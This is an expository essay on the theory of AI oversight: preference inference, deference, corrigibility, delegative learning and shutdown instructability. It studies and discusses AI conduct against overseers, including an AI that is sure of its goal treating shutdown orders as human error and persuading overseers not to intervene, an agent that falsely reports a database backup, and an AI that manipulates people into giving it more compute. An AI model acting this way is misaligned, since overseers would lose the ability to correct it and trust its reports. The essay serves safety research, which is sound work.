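To correct a person's mistakes, an AI has to know which of her decisions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot learn this from her behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, called her policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that policy from that reward function.

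An overseer who approves file clean-ups and blocks database deletions may be perfectly rational and want exactly what she chooses. She may want nothing and be acting from habit. Or she may want the databases deleted and the clutter kept, and get every decision wrong. All three accounts fit her record equally well, yet her error rate is 0% on the first and 100% on the last. More data can't show which is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows her complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

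Choosing the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, makes things worse here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, the three crude accounts are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. The account a sensible person would give, with real values and a realistic list of human failings, is longer. Reversing both the values and the planner in that sensible account produces one that is about as simple but recommends the opposite of everything she wants. These results are partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language that favoured the right answer, but doing so would require knowing the answer.

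An AI in this position also has no policy that is guaranteed to be safe. Whatever it does, its regret (the value lost compared with the best policy) is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Grigorev's decision to let the destroy command run illustrates the problem. An AI that saw only his approvals could conclude that he wanted to delete his course platform. Readers of his account know that he didn't, partly because he spent the next day trying to get it back. But that inference assumes that people's frantic efforts to undo a decision are better evidence of what they value than the decision itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that an AI cannot derive them from observation. People do seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

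### What extra assumptions restore

Noisy rationality is one such assumption. If it is true, an AI can recover from orders both the ranking of actions and how often the overseer picks something other than the best. If it is false, it can make the AI confident for no reason. Suppose an overseer has stopped reading and approves everything. The AI thinks a routine action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to her, and it assumes she is noisily rational with β = 1. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the action is good by about 2.7. After ten approvals the AI puts the odds at about 22,000 to 1, although the approvals carried no information. An AI that allowed for the possibility of an inattentive overseer would be less sure, but it could not tell from the approvals alone whether she was inattentive or satisfied with the actions.

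Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the values inferred from it become useless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they set out to find exact conditions for the errors each model can tolerate, so that researchers know how much error they have to remove. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a wide class of models, including the three most common, which all assume that people act optimally or nearly so. It also states that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error, so researchers need to establish which errors can be tolerated. Theorem 5 gives one example, that maximum likelihood tolerates any error in β, whereas missing features can make a robot worse than useless.

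Other researchers model particular failings instead of general noise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning or overvaluing immediate rewards. This works to the extent that the list of biases is complete. Another approach is to learn how people err from cases where the right answer is known. A company could slip an obviously destructive command into an overseer's queue and see whether she approves it. After enough trials, it could estimate m, her missed-stop rate. The normative assumption here is the company's own judgement that the command was bad. Few would dispute that judgement for an unprompted deletion of a live database, but it is harder to make for decisions on which an AI and its overseer might reasonably disagree.

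Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid the problem by not having the AI learn what any particular person wants. Instead, it would aim to keep people able to reach a wide range of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. But it still needs a model of how people would behave given each possible goal, including the mistakes they would make. If it overestimated their competence, it would do little to protect them from options they are likely to misuse.

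### Fully updated deference

Critics of the off-switch game argue that once an AI has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. They call this the problem of fully updated deference, and it would apply even to an AI that could separate people's values from their mistakes. Theorem 2 describes the same process, in which the robot's obedience declines to the rate at which the human happens to be right.

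A defender can reply that the AI should behave this way, because no rational agent would defer indefinitely to someone it had good reason to think mistaken, and an AI that has really learned what people value overrides them only when they are about to harm their own interests. This reply is sound for a robot that meets the conditions of Theorem 1, but an AI can resolve all its uncertainty and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is certain about the paperclips but unsure about the colour, so it will listen to people about the colour. Once it has settled on one, it will learn nothing from what people say about paperclips and will treat an order to stop as human error.

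Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that once an AI regards its goal as settled, it no longer treats an override as useful evidence. It sees a possible override only as a threat to finishing its work, even if its goal is human welfare. Such an AI has no reason to harm the people who can stop it, but it has a reason to make them less likely to try, which it can do by persuading them or making itself indispensable. Clark notes one exception. An AI that is sure of its goal may still doubt its own skill in pursuing it, and it then has a reason to keep an overseer who catches its errors. That reason lasts until the AI outgrows her help.

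### Deferring because the AI's values are unverified

All of these arguments use the AI's beliefs as the standard for judging the overseer. Designers have another reason to want deference, because they don't know whether the AI's beliefs and values are any good. Carey observes that people need a shutdown button for when everything else they relied on has failed. A designer who takes that possibility seriously may want an AI to defer even to an overseer who errs more often than the AI believes it errs itself.

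OpenAI sets out what it wants from its models in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgement where instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rules out most of what the inferring robot does. The passage warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it must not treat a decision it predicts the user would eventually make as one the user has already made, which is what an inferring robot does whenever it disobeys.

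The Spec includes a milder form of correction. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should warn people who are about to make a mistake and then let them make it. A new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report disagreements and any sign that oversight has been compromised. An AI that follows these rules can still reduce its overseer's errors by telling her what she has missed, but she still makes the decision.

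OpenAI's reasons are partly about authority. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. That objection would hold even if the models' judgement were excellent. The argument from unverified values rests on a weaker premise, that training may not have worked, and OpenAI grants something like it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, quotes OpenAI's statement that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue than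 on rules of action. The argument applies there too, since training can fail to produce a good character just as it can fail to teach a rule.

The confident hotel assistant believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so it should ignore any overseer who errs more than 1.2% of the time. Suppose the designers see a 5% chance that this estimate is wrong and the booking is really worth −1,000. From their point of view, the expected gain G is 95% of 40.5, or about 38.5, and the expected loss L is 95% of 0.5 plus 5% of 1,000, or about 50.5. That small doubt raises the highest tolerable error rate to about 43%, so an overseer only slightly better than a coin toss would be good enough.

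If the overseer errs 2% of the time, waiting for her answer loses 0.32 per booking when the assistant's estimate is sound and saves 980 when it is worthless. The designers should therefore want the assistant to wait if they think there is more than about one chance in 3,000 that its estimate is worthless.

More doubt doesn't always make a poor overseer more acceptable, however:

| Chance that the AI's estimate is worthless | G | L | Highest tolerable error rate |
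|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 40.5 | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| 1% | 40.1 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 5% | 38.5 | 50.5 | 43% |
| 20% | 32.4 | 200.4 | 14% |

The limit peaks at 50% when the doubt is just under 4%, and then falls. Beyond that point, letting the assistant act without asking is worse than not using it, so the overseer has to be good enough to justify switching it on at all, and has to be better still as the designers' trust in it decreases.

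These are the designers' figures, and the assistant still believes its own. If it maximizes expected value, it will keep to the 1.2% limit. The designers could try to make it share their doubt, but it would then look for evidence about whether its estimates were sound and judge that evidence with the same possibly faulty model. The AI that confused two actions in Carey's example would have found nothing wrong. So the argument gives designers a reason to make an AI defer, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to want to.

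The 43% figure also assumes that the overseer spots the disaster as reliably as she spots anything else. In this example the disaster accounts for 99% of L, so her record on ordinary bookings is almost no evidence of whether she is good enough. She may well do worse on the disaster, because a faulty assistant would present the ruinous booking with the same confidence as any other and the same mistaken reasons for it. Suppose she errs 2% of the time on ordinary bookings but misses 90% of the disasters. Asking her is then worth about −7, compared with −12 for letting the assistant book without asking and 0 for leaving it switched off. She must catch at least a quarter of the disasters for the assistant to be worth running.

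## The view that the overseer must avoid irreversible mistakes

In the last hotel example, a single disaster mattered more than any number of ordinary bookings. Kosoy builds a theory of learning on that difference. If the overseer, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, never makes an irreversible mistake, an AI that consults her can end up doing nearly as well as if it had known the best course of action from the start.

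### Why trial and error fails where there are traps

Kosoy's example is a world with two states. The AI starts in a state where action a earns a reward of 1 per round and changes nothing. Action b moves it to the other state, where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. A second world is identical except that a and b are swapped. If the AI doesn't know which world it is in, either first move leads to the trap in one of them. Over 1,000 rounds, any rule will lose about 500 of the possible 1,000 points, on average, in at least one of the two worlds. Being more intelligent wouldn't help the AI, because it can only find out which world it is in by making the move.

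Learning theorists call this shortfall from the best policy regret. They usually count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. An ordinary mistake adds a limited amount to regret, but a trap adds an amount proportional to the number of rounds that remain, so falling into one is enough to make the learner fail.

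Most of the theory avoids this problem. Some researchers assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the learner to the start after each episode or compare it only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. By that last standard, an AI that has wrecked a spaceship gets a perfect score from then on, because none of its remaining actions make any difference. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Suppose an AI in the two-state world already knows the right action but still picks between the two actions at random 1% of the time. It then has a 0.5% chance of choosing the wrong action in each round, and its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without doing so is about 0.7%.

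To do better, the AI needs some prior knowledge of what is dangerous. People have that knowledge for any task they can already do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Kosoy therefore lets the AI hand control to a person.

### The sane advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, the AI can either act or delegate. When it delegates, the advisor picks an action, which takes effect as if the AI had chosen it. The AI sees what she did and what happened next. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every situation:

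- she never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and
- she takes an optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

The number ε can be as small as one likes, as long as it is above zero.

An action destroys long-term value if it lowers the best average reward that the AI could still expect over an unlimited future. Permanently cutting the reward from 1 to 0.99 counts, although few people would call it a catastrophe. So does taking a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent loss when another action would have avoided the risk. A day's outage doesn't count, because its effect on the average shrinks to zero over time. "Never" means that the advisor's probability of taking a value-destroying action is exactly zero.

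Apart from avoiding irreversible mistakes, the overseer needs very little competence. Where no action is a trap, as with a row of ten slot machines that pay out at different rates, an advisor who picks a machine at random is ε-sane for any ε below 10%. An overseer who decided at random was worthless in the off-switch game, but Kosoy's AI can use one because it sees its own rewards and can find out for itself which machine pays best. It needs the advisor only to learn what is safe to try. It shouldn't delegate to her forever, though, because she would go on choosing at random.

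This low bar therefore depends on a correct reward signal, which the off-switch game was designed to do without.

### How the AI decides when to ask

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The AI starts with a finite list of hypotheses and treats them as equally likely. Each one describes how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves, and under each one the advisor is ε-sane.
2. At regular intervals, the AI draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability. It plans to act as would be best if that hypothesis were true.
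3. Before each action, it checks the whole list. If there is any remaining hypothesis under which the advisor would never take that action in that situation, it delegates. Otherwise it goes ahead.
4. After each round, it updates the probabilities using everything it has seen, including the advisor's choices. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, η.

If the AI discards the hypothesis it was acting on, it takes any action that passes the check until the next draw. If no action passes, it delegates.

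The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action she might take is safe. The AI only has to be confident that she might take an action, even if it never sees her do so. It discards unlikely hypotheses because a single far-fetched one could otherwise make it go on asking indefinitely. In doing so, it might discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most η times the number of other hypotheses.

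In the two-state world, the AI has two hypotheses: either a is safe and the advisor takes a, or b is safe and she takes b. Whichever hypothesis the AI draws, its planned action fails the check, because the advisor would never take that action under the other hypothesis. So the AI delegates. When the advisor takes a, the AI learns that a is safe, because she would never take it if it led to the trap. The AI can then act alone after a single delegation, whereas it could not have learned which action was safe by trial and error without risking the trap.

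A worse advisor makes the AI's learning slower but no more dangerous. If the example also included a harmless, useless action, and the advisor chose it nine times out of ten, the AI would learn nothing from those rounds. It would have to delegate ten times on average before she revealed which of the other actions is safe. If she chose the useless action 99 times out of 100, it would have to delegate a hundred times on average.

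### What a worse advisor costs

Kosoy proves that, for a long enough planning horizon, the AI's regret is below

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

- Regret is a share of the maximum possible value, between 0 and 1.
- N is the number of hypotheses and A is the number of actions.
- t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, averaged over the hypotheses.
- γ is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. The AI's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds.
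- C is a constant.

When ε is small, the bound grows with the fourth root of 1/ε. An advisor who is sixteen times less likely to take the best action only doubles the bound, and a horizon sixteen times as long reverses that increase. The AI has to ask this advisor more often, since the bound on the number of delegations rises eightfold. But that number grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so an AI that plans for 10,000 times as many rounds makes only about ten times as many delegations.

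The AI's own ignorance lengthens the required horizon much more. Doubling the number of hypotheses requires a horizon more than 64 times as long to keep the same bound on regret. The true hypothesis must also be among those the AI considers, and the designers must set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular horizon.

### One chance in a million

All of this depends on the advisor having exactly zero chance of entering a trap. Suppose that in the two-state world she has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the wrong action by accident, and that the AI's hypotheses accurately allow for this. Under every hypothesis she might then take either action, so both actions pass the check. The AI acts on whichever hypothesis it draws without asking her, and has a 50% chance of falling into the trap on its first move, just as it would with no advisor.

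One could repair this particular failure by letting an action pass only if the advisor would take it reasonably often. If she takes a good action at least 1% of the time and makes a fatal slip once in a million, any cutoff between those rates separates the two. But this works only if her fatal mistakes are much rarer than her good choices in every situation she might face. Grigorev didn't meet this condition, because he was likely to let the destroy command run given what he believed about the state file.

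A cutoff also does not prevent mistakes the advisor makes while she is in control. If she has a chance s of making a fatal mistake each time the AI delegates to her, the chance of disaster over D delegations is roughly s × D, as long as that product is small. Longer horizons require more delegations, so s has to fall as the horizon grows to keep that chance low.

### Mistakes that add up to a limited loss

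An earlier version of the theory, Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an idea of how careful the advisor has to be. In that version only the advisor knows the reward, so the AI has to learn from her both what is safe and what is valuable. A noisily rational advisor qualifies if her noise level β shrinks faster than t^(−2/3), where t is now the number of rounds that the AI plans for. (Kosoy uses the inverse convention, in which the advisor's rationality must grow faster than t^(2/3).)

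Kosoy illustrates this with three actions: one leads to a trap, one earns nothing for a round and one earns 1. Let t be 1,000 and β be exactly t^(−2/3), or 0.01, with the total value of the future scaled to 1. Wasting a round loses only a thousandth of that value, so the advisor is only about 10% more likely to take the useful action than the useless one. The trap loses nearly all of it, so her chance of taking it is around e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44).

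On her own, such an advisor would obtain only about half of the available value, while the AI obtains nearly all of it. Over t rounds, the AI delegates to her on the order of t^(2/3) times (about 100 times in 1,000 rounds, or 10,000 in a million), identifies the action she takes most often, and repeats that action from then on.

By the same arithmetic, an AI can tolerate an overseer with bounded suboptimality, whose choices never fall short of the best by more than a fixed amount. The loss from consulting her is at most that amount times the number of questions. If each answer wastes up to an hour and the AI asks 10,000 questions in a million one-hour rounds, it loses at most 1% of its time. The percentage falls as the AI learns to ask less often. If a mistake can be a trap, there is no such limit, because a single bad answer may ruin all the remaining rounds.

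A reader objected that a noisily rational advisor always has some chance of entering the trap. Kosoy answered that the theorem is about a different advisor for each planning horizon, and that the chance falls to zero as the horizon gets longer. The reader took this to mean that the advisor becomes more careful as the potential harm from the trap rises. A person whose error rate stays the same regardless of the stakes would not meet the condition.

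### Attempts to ask less of the advisor

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) introduced the sane advisor as a weaker requirement, made possible by letting the AI see the reward. It also allowed for corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the advisor are no longer reliable. An advisor sane in this sense never leads the AI into a corrupt state, so the AI can learn to avoid those states as it avoids traps. *New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that under certain assumptions this protects the AI's reward and advice channels from tampering, and that the general protection from traps also covers harmful changes the AI might make to itself.

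Kosoy nevertheless conceded in 2017 that the requirement was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". One difficulty is that an advisor who avoids every trap must already be able to handle every threat. If a disaster becomes more likely with each day of delay, hesitating also destroys long-term value, so a sane advisor would have to respond in the best possible way. She would then not need the AI's help with the problem people might most want it to solve.

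MIRI describes a variant in which the AI can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent on her own. The advisor has to be sane only once the danger has passed, and until then she may slowly lose long-term value. In one of Kosoy's examples, a catastrophe can happen at any step until somebody commits to the right sequence of binary digits. The advisor would recognize the right sequence, but she searches so aimlessly that the catastrophe will almost certainly come first. The AI has a list of candidates. It writes one out and lets her decide whether to commit to it, and with her help it almost always succeeds in time. In this variant, the advisor only has to be good at recognizing a solution, though she must hardly ever commit to a wrong one.

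Using a quantilizer might also weaken the requirement. This kind of AI samples from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a trusted person might take, instead of searching for the best action. If it samples from the top tenth, an action that the person would take with a probability of 0.01% has at most a 0.1% probability of being chosen. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this idea to sequences of decisions. With such an AI, the requirement could allow the overseer a very small chance of making a fatal mistake. But the AI may multiply that chance, up to tenfold in this example, and it is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy.

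A later proposal applies the same method over short periods. The AI favours behaviour after which the user is likely to report a high chance of success, while staying close to what the user might have done anyway. The overseer no longer has to avoid every trap, but a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* notes that the proposal still requires people to behave well in certain ways, such as giving well-calibrated estimates of success.

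### Asking a mentor for help

Kosoy requires a perfectly safe advisor and guarantees nearly optimal results. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow the overseer to be dangerous. They guarantee only that the AI will be almost as safe as this overseer, whom they call the mentor.

In each round, the AI sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what she would do. An action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, assuming none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, so two rounds with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.8 give a 72% chance. The AI never sees these payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole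 run minus its own. This total regret has to approach zero, and a low average per round is not enough, because a tiny risk in every round can add up to near-certain disaster.

To learn without trying things out, the AI has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the payoff, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. In words, if the AI uses the mentor's action from a similar situation, its extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, the AI adds at most one percentage point of risk.

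This assumption is not enough. By Theorem 4.1, if an AI's questions to the mentor become a vanishing share of the rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other.

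Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the AI asks 1,000 questions. It can know the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the others it has to guess, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of 0.0025%, so the AI's chance of getting through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The solution is to assume that the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn. Her policy must belong to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if there were no danger of catastrophe. In the example with 10,000 sections, she follows no such rule because her choices form an arbitrary pattern.

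If the mentor is learnable, the algorithm keeps a weighted list of the policies she might be following. It questions her at random times and lowers the weight of policies that predicted her answer wrongly. It also asks whenever it is considering an action she has not told it to take in any similar situation. The weighting keeps its mistakes few, and because it asks about unfamiliar situations, each mistake does little harm. As the number of rounds grows, both its total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero (Theorem 5.2).

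*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an AI that has to earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. Its actions can have permanent effects, and nobody resets it. The AI's regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when both start from the same state and act separately. If the mentor's first action leads to high rewards forever and the AI's leads to low rewards forever, the AI's regret grows in every later round. Theorem 10 shows that regret and the number of questions the AI asks the mentor can nevertheless both grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

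When situations take many numbers to describe, however, the bound on the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound grows with the number of rounds raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving constants aside, over a million rounds this limits the AI to asking in roughly 3% of rounds if n is 1, 53% if n is 10, and 93% if n is 100. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, although some initial data from the mentor could reduce the number of questions considerably.

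The AI also needs a perfect sense of which situations are alike. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps just above 3 mm, the AI has to treat the two as dissimilar. An AI that fails to notice it is in unfamiliar territory won't ask for help there, however good its mentor is.

The 2025 paper compares its approach with Kosoy's. Kosoy's AI can earn more than its advisor, while the AI of Plaut and colleagues is guaranteed only to approach its mentor's level. On the other hand, Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a short enough list of hypotheses to compute with, and in real life an AI will probably never see exactly the same situation twice. (The paper also says that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states. The published bound contains no such term and grows with the number of hypotheses.)

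### The AI survives about as long as its mentor would

A guarantee relative to the mentor is worth only as much as the mentor. If she has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, her chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. An AI with almost no regret is promised about the same, and someone who relied on it would probably see a catastrophe. The figures change quickly with the length of the run:

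| Mentor's risk per step | Survives 100 steps | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an irreversible mistake, the mentor needs a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step. For a million steps, the risk must be about 1 in 100 million. So although Plaut and colleagues prove their theorem for any mentor, the result is acceptable only if the mentor meets nearly the same standard as Kosoy's advisor. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

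These risks are averages over all steps, most of which may be harmless. If only one situation in 1,000 allows a fatal mistake and the mentor makes that mistake 10% of the time, her risk per step is 0.01%, and she has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without making one. A fairly unreliable mentor could therefore be good enough where traps are rare. Reducing the number of traps, for instance by keeping backups that the AI cannot delete, improves the odds just as much as training her to make fewer mistakes.

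Before Plaut and colleagues, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed agents that ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues write that most of this earlier work addresses only safety. Where it does include guarantees about reward, they compare the agent only with what it could still achieve after its past errors, a standard by which the AI that wrecked the spaceship is doing well.

An AI could also imitate the mentor instead of learning when to ask her. If the imitation is close enough that no event over a whole run is more than one percentage point more likely under the AI than under the mentor, then a disaster she would cause in 2% of runs would occur in at most 3% of the AI's runs. This guarantee is again relative to the mentor, and it depends on how good the imitation is.

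Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, study a safeguard of this kind that they note is used by developers of the most advanced language models: reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a base model that only predicts. They show that the penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. Part of the reason is that a predictor that is uncertain what a careful person would do in a strange situation has to give some probability to things she would never do. This small positive probability also defeats the safety check in Kosoy's algorithm.

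### Choosing an action and approving one

The humans in these theories choose actions themselves, whereas the overseer of an AI agent usually judges actions that the agent proposes. A person can be safe in one role but not the other. Grigorev lost his database as an approver, but by his own account he would not have made the mistake working by hand, so he might have kept the database had he been acting as a mentor. If a theorem requires an advisor who never enters a trap, evidence that a person works safely alone does not show that they can safely approve an AI's proposals.

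Handing control to the human would not fully remove the difficulty, because she may have to take over partway through a plan she didn't make. Someone who would never cause a nuclear accident on her own might cause one if an AI asked her to finish a reactor it had half built. Kosoy suggests that the human advisor keep a written record of her reasoning as she works. An AI that does only what she might do would then have to keep one too, and she could read it before deciding how to continue.

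## The view that the overseer only has to know when to stop the AI

Kosoy's advisor sometimes has to take over from the AI, so she must know how to act safely herself. An overseer who can only stop the AI has an easier job, because she doesn't need to know what it should do instead. If stopping is harmless, she can order a stop whenever she is in doubt. But this view requires more of the AI, which has to obey even when it thinks she is wrong.

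### Accepting correction without agreeing with it

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators "regard as" a corrective intervention, so the creators don't have to be right. If an AI accepted only the corrections it agreed with, its creators couldn't rely on it to let them fix faulty goals, because it would use those same goals to judge the correction.

A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a shutdown button or other safety measure breaks, the AI tends to repair it, or at least reports the fault. When the AI modifies itself or creates other systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

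Soares and colleagues doubt that making an AI unsure of its values would be enough. If its designers made a mistake in telling it how to learn those values, it would still resist having that mistake corrected, like the AI that was unsure only about the colour of its paperclips.

They also examine rewarding the AI for shutting down. If the reward is too low, the AI gains by keeping people from pressing the button, while if it is too high, the AI gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to frighten them. A reward that exactly matches what the AI would get by continuing makes it indifferent to being shut down. But as Carey and Everitt point out, an indifferent AI has no reason to make sure the human gives the right instruction.

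### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt turn part of this idea into a theorem. In their model, the AI acts first, and its actions may affect what the human knows and whether she wants it to stop. She then decides whether to ask for shutdown, and the AI decides whether to comply. The result has some utility for her, with 0 as the neutral level. They set three conditions:

- Obedience: if she asks, the AI shuts down with probability 1, along with any other agents it has created.
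- Vigilance: she asks whenever, on the information she has, letting the AI continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- Caution: shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

An AI is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and its behaviour keeps the human vigilant. Without the caution requirement, an AI could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster, and a vigilant human would then let it continue even if it was doing harm.

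Together, the conditions guarantee that the expected outcome is no worse than neutral (Proposition 6). The proof compares what happens with what would have happened if the AI had shut down:

1. Take any situation the human might be in, described by everything she knows.
2. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, vigilance means that she asks for shutdown, and obedience means that she gets it. The outcome is then the same as shutting down.
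3. If continuing would be at least as good, she may let the AI continue, and the expected outcome is at least as good as shutting down. She may also stop it anyway, and the outcome is again the same as shutting down.
4. So in every situation, the expected outcome is at least as good as shutting down. The same is therefore true on average over all situations.
5. By caution, shutting down is worth at least 0 on average, so the expected outcome is at least 0 too.

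The proof doesn't assume anything about the AI's goals or require a formula for the human's mistakes, but its conclusion holds only on average. A vigilant human can still fail to prevent a disaster if nothing she knew suggested it was coming.

### An overseer who always says stop

An overseer who always stops the AI is perfectly vigilant, but her false-stop rate is 100% and the AI never does anything useful. Carey and Everitt explicitly allow the human to ask for shutdown more often than necessary. Their theorem rules out harm on average but doesn't guarantee any benefit.

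An overseer can be vigilant without having a low missed-stop rate. Suppose she can't tell good actions from bad and knows only that 90% are worth 10 and the rest are worth −50. Letting the AI continue is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, so she may approve everything. She then misses every harmful action but is still vigilant, because she has made sensible use of the little she knows.

If deciding when to stop the AI is this simple, perhaps the AI could do it. Carey and Everitt call an AI shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have to ask it to, whatever she actually says. If the AI is also cautious, this too guarantees an outcome no worse than neutral, without anyone having to supervise. But the human is no longer in control. In one version of their chatbot example, the chatbot manipulates the user, works out what she really wants, and correctly does the opposite of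 what she tells it. If her values changed so that she simply wanted it to obey, the result would be worth −1 to her, whereas shutting down would be worth 0.

They prove that an AI is safe against such changes of mind, meaning it never does worse on average than shutdown, if and only if it is obedient and keeps her vigilant (Theorem 14). The result covers only changes of mind that don't themselves make her less vigilant.

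### What the overseer has to know about the AI

Vigilance is a stricter requirement than it may seem, because the expected utilities in its definition depend on the AI's actual policy, including what the AI will do later, and not on the policy the human believes it is following.

Suppose an agent tells its overseer that it has backed up a database and asks to delete the original, which would save her an hour. If the agent reports a backup only after checking that one exists, the deletion gains her that hour. If it reports a backup regardless, and half the time there isn't one, the deletion loses a hundred hours in those cases, and the average result is 0.5 − 50 = −49.5 hours. The overseer sees the same message from either agent. To be vigilant, she must refuse the dishonest agent's request but may approve the honest agent's. She therefore has to know which agent she is dealing with, unless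 she refuses both.

A deceptive AI can therefore make an overseer fail the condition even if she works as carefully as before. For this reason, Carey and Everitt treat shutdown instructability as a joint property of an AI and a particular human.

Keeping the overseer vigilant doesn't rule out all manipulation either. In one of their examples, an AI cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. Letting the AI continue is still better on balance than stopping it, so a vigilant overseer need not object.

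It is also unclear how to build an AI that ensures vigilance. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that does the AI's task subject to their three conditions, but directly checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could tell the AI to maximize it, and would have much less need for a human who can stop it.

### What a missed stop costs

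Carey and Everitt require vigilance with probability 1, which no real person can offer. Their proof can be adapted to show how much a lapse matters. Let δ be the overall probability that a stop is needed but doesn't happen, whether because the human fails to ask or because the AI ignores her. Let D be the most by which continuing can ever be worse than stopping. When no needed stop is missed, the comparison in the proof still holds. When one is missed, the outcome is worse than shutting down by at most D. So

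expected outcome ≥ value of shutting down − δD ≥ −δD

If δ is 1 in 10,000 and D is 1,000,000, the expected outcome is at least −100. This worst case assumes that every missed stop does the maximum damage and that the AI otherwise achieves nothing. If its useful work were worth more than 100 on average, the expected outcome would be positive. Raising the bound to −1 would require a δ of 1 in a million. If a missed stop could destroy everything people value, D would be so large that the overseer would have to be nearly as reliable as Kosoy's advisor.

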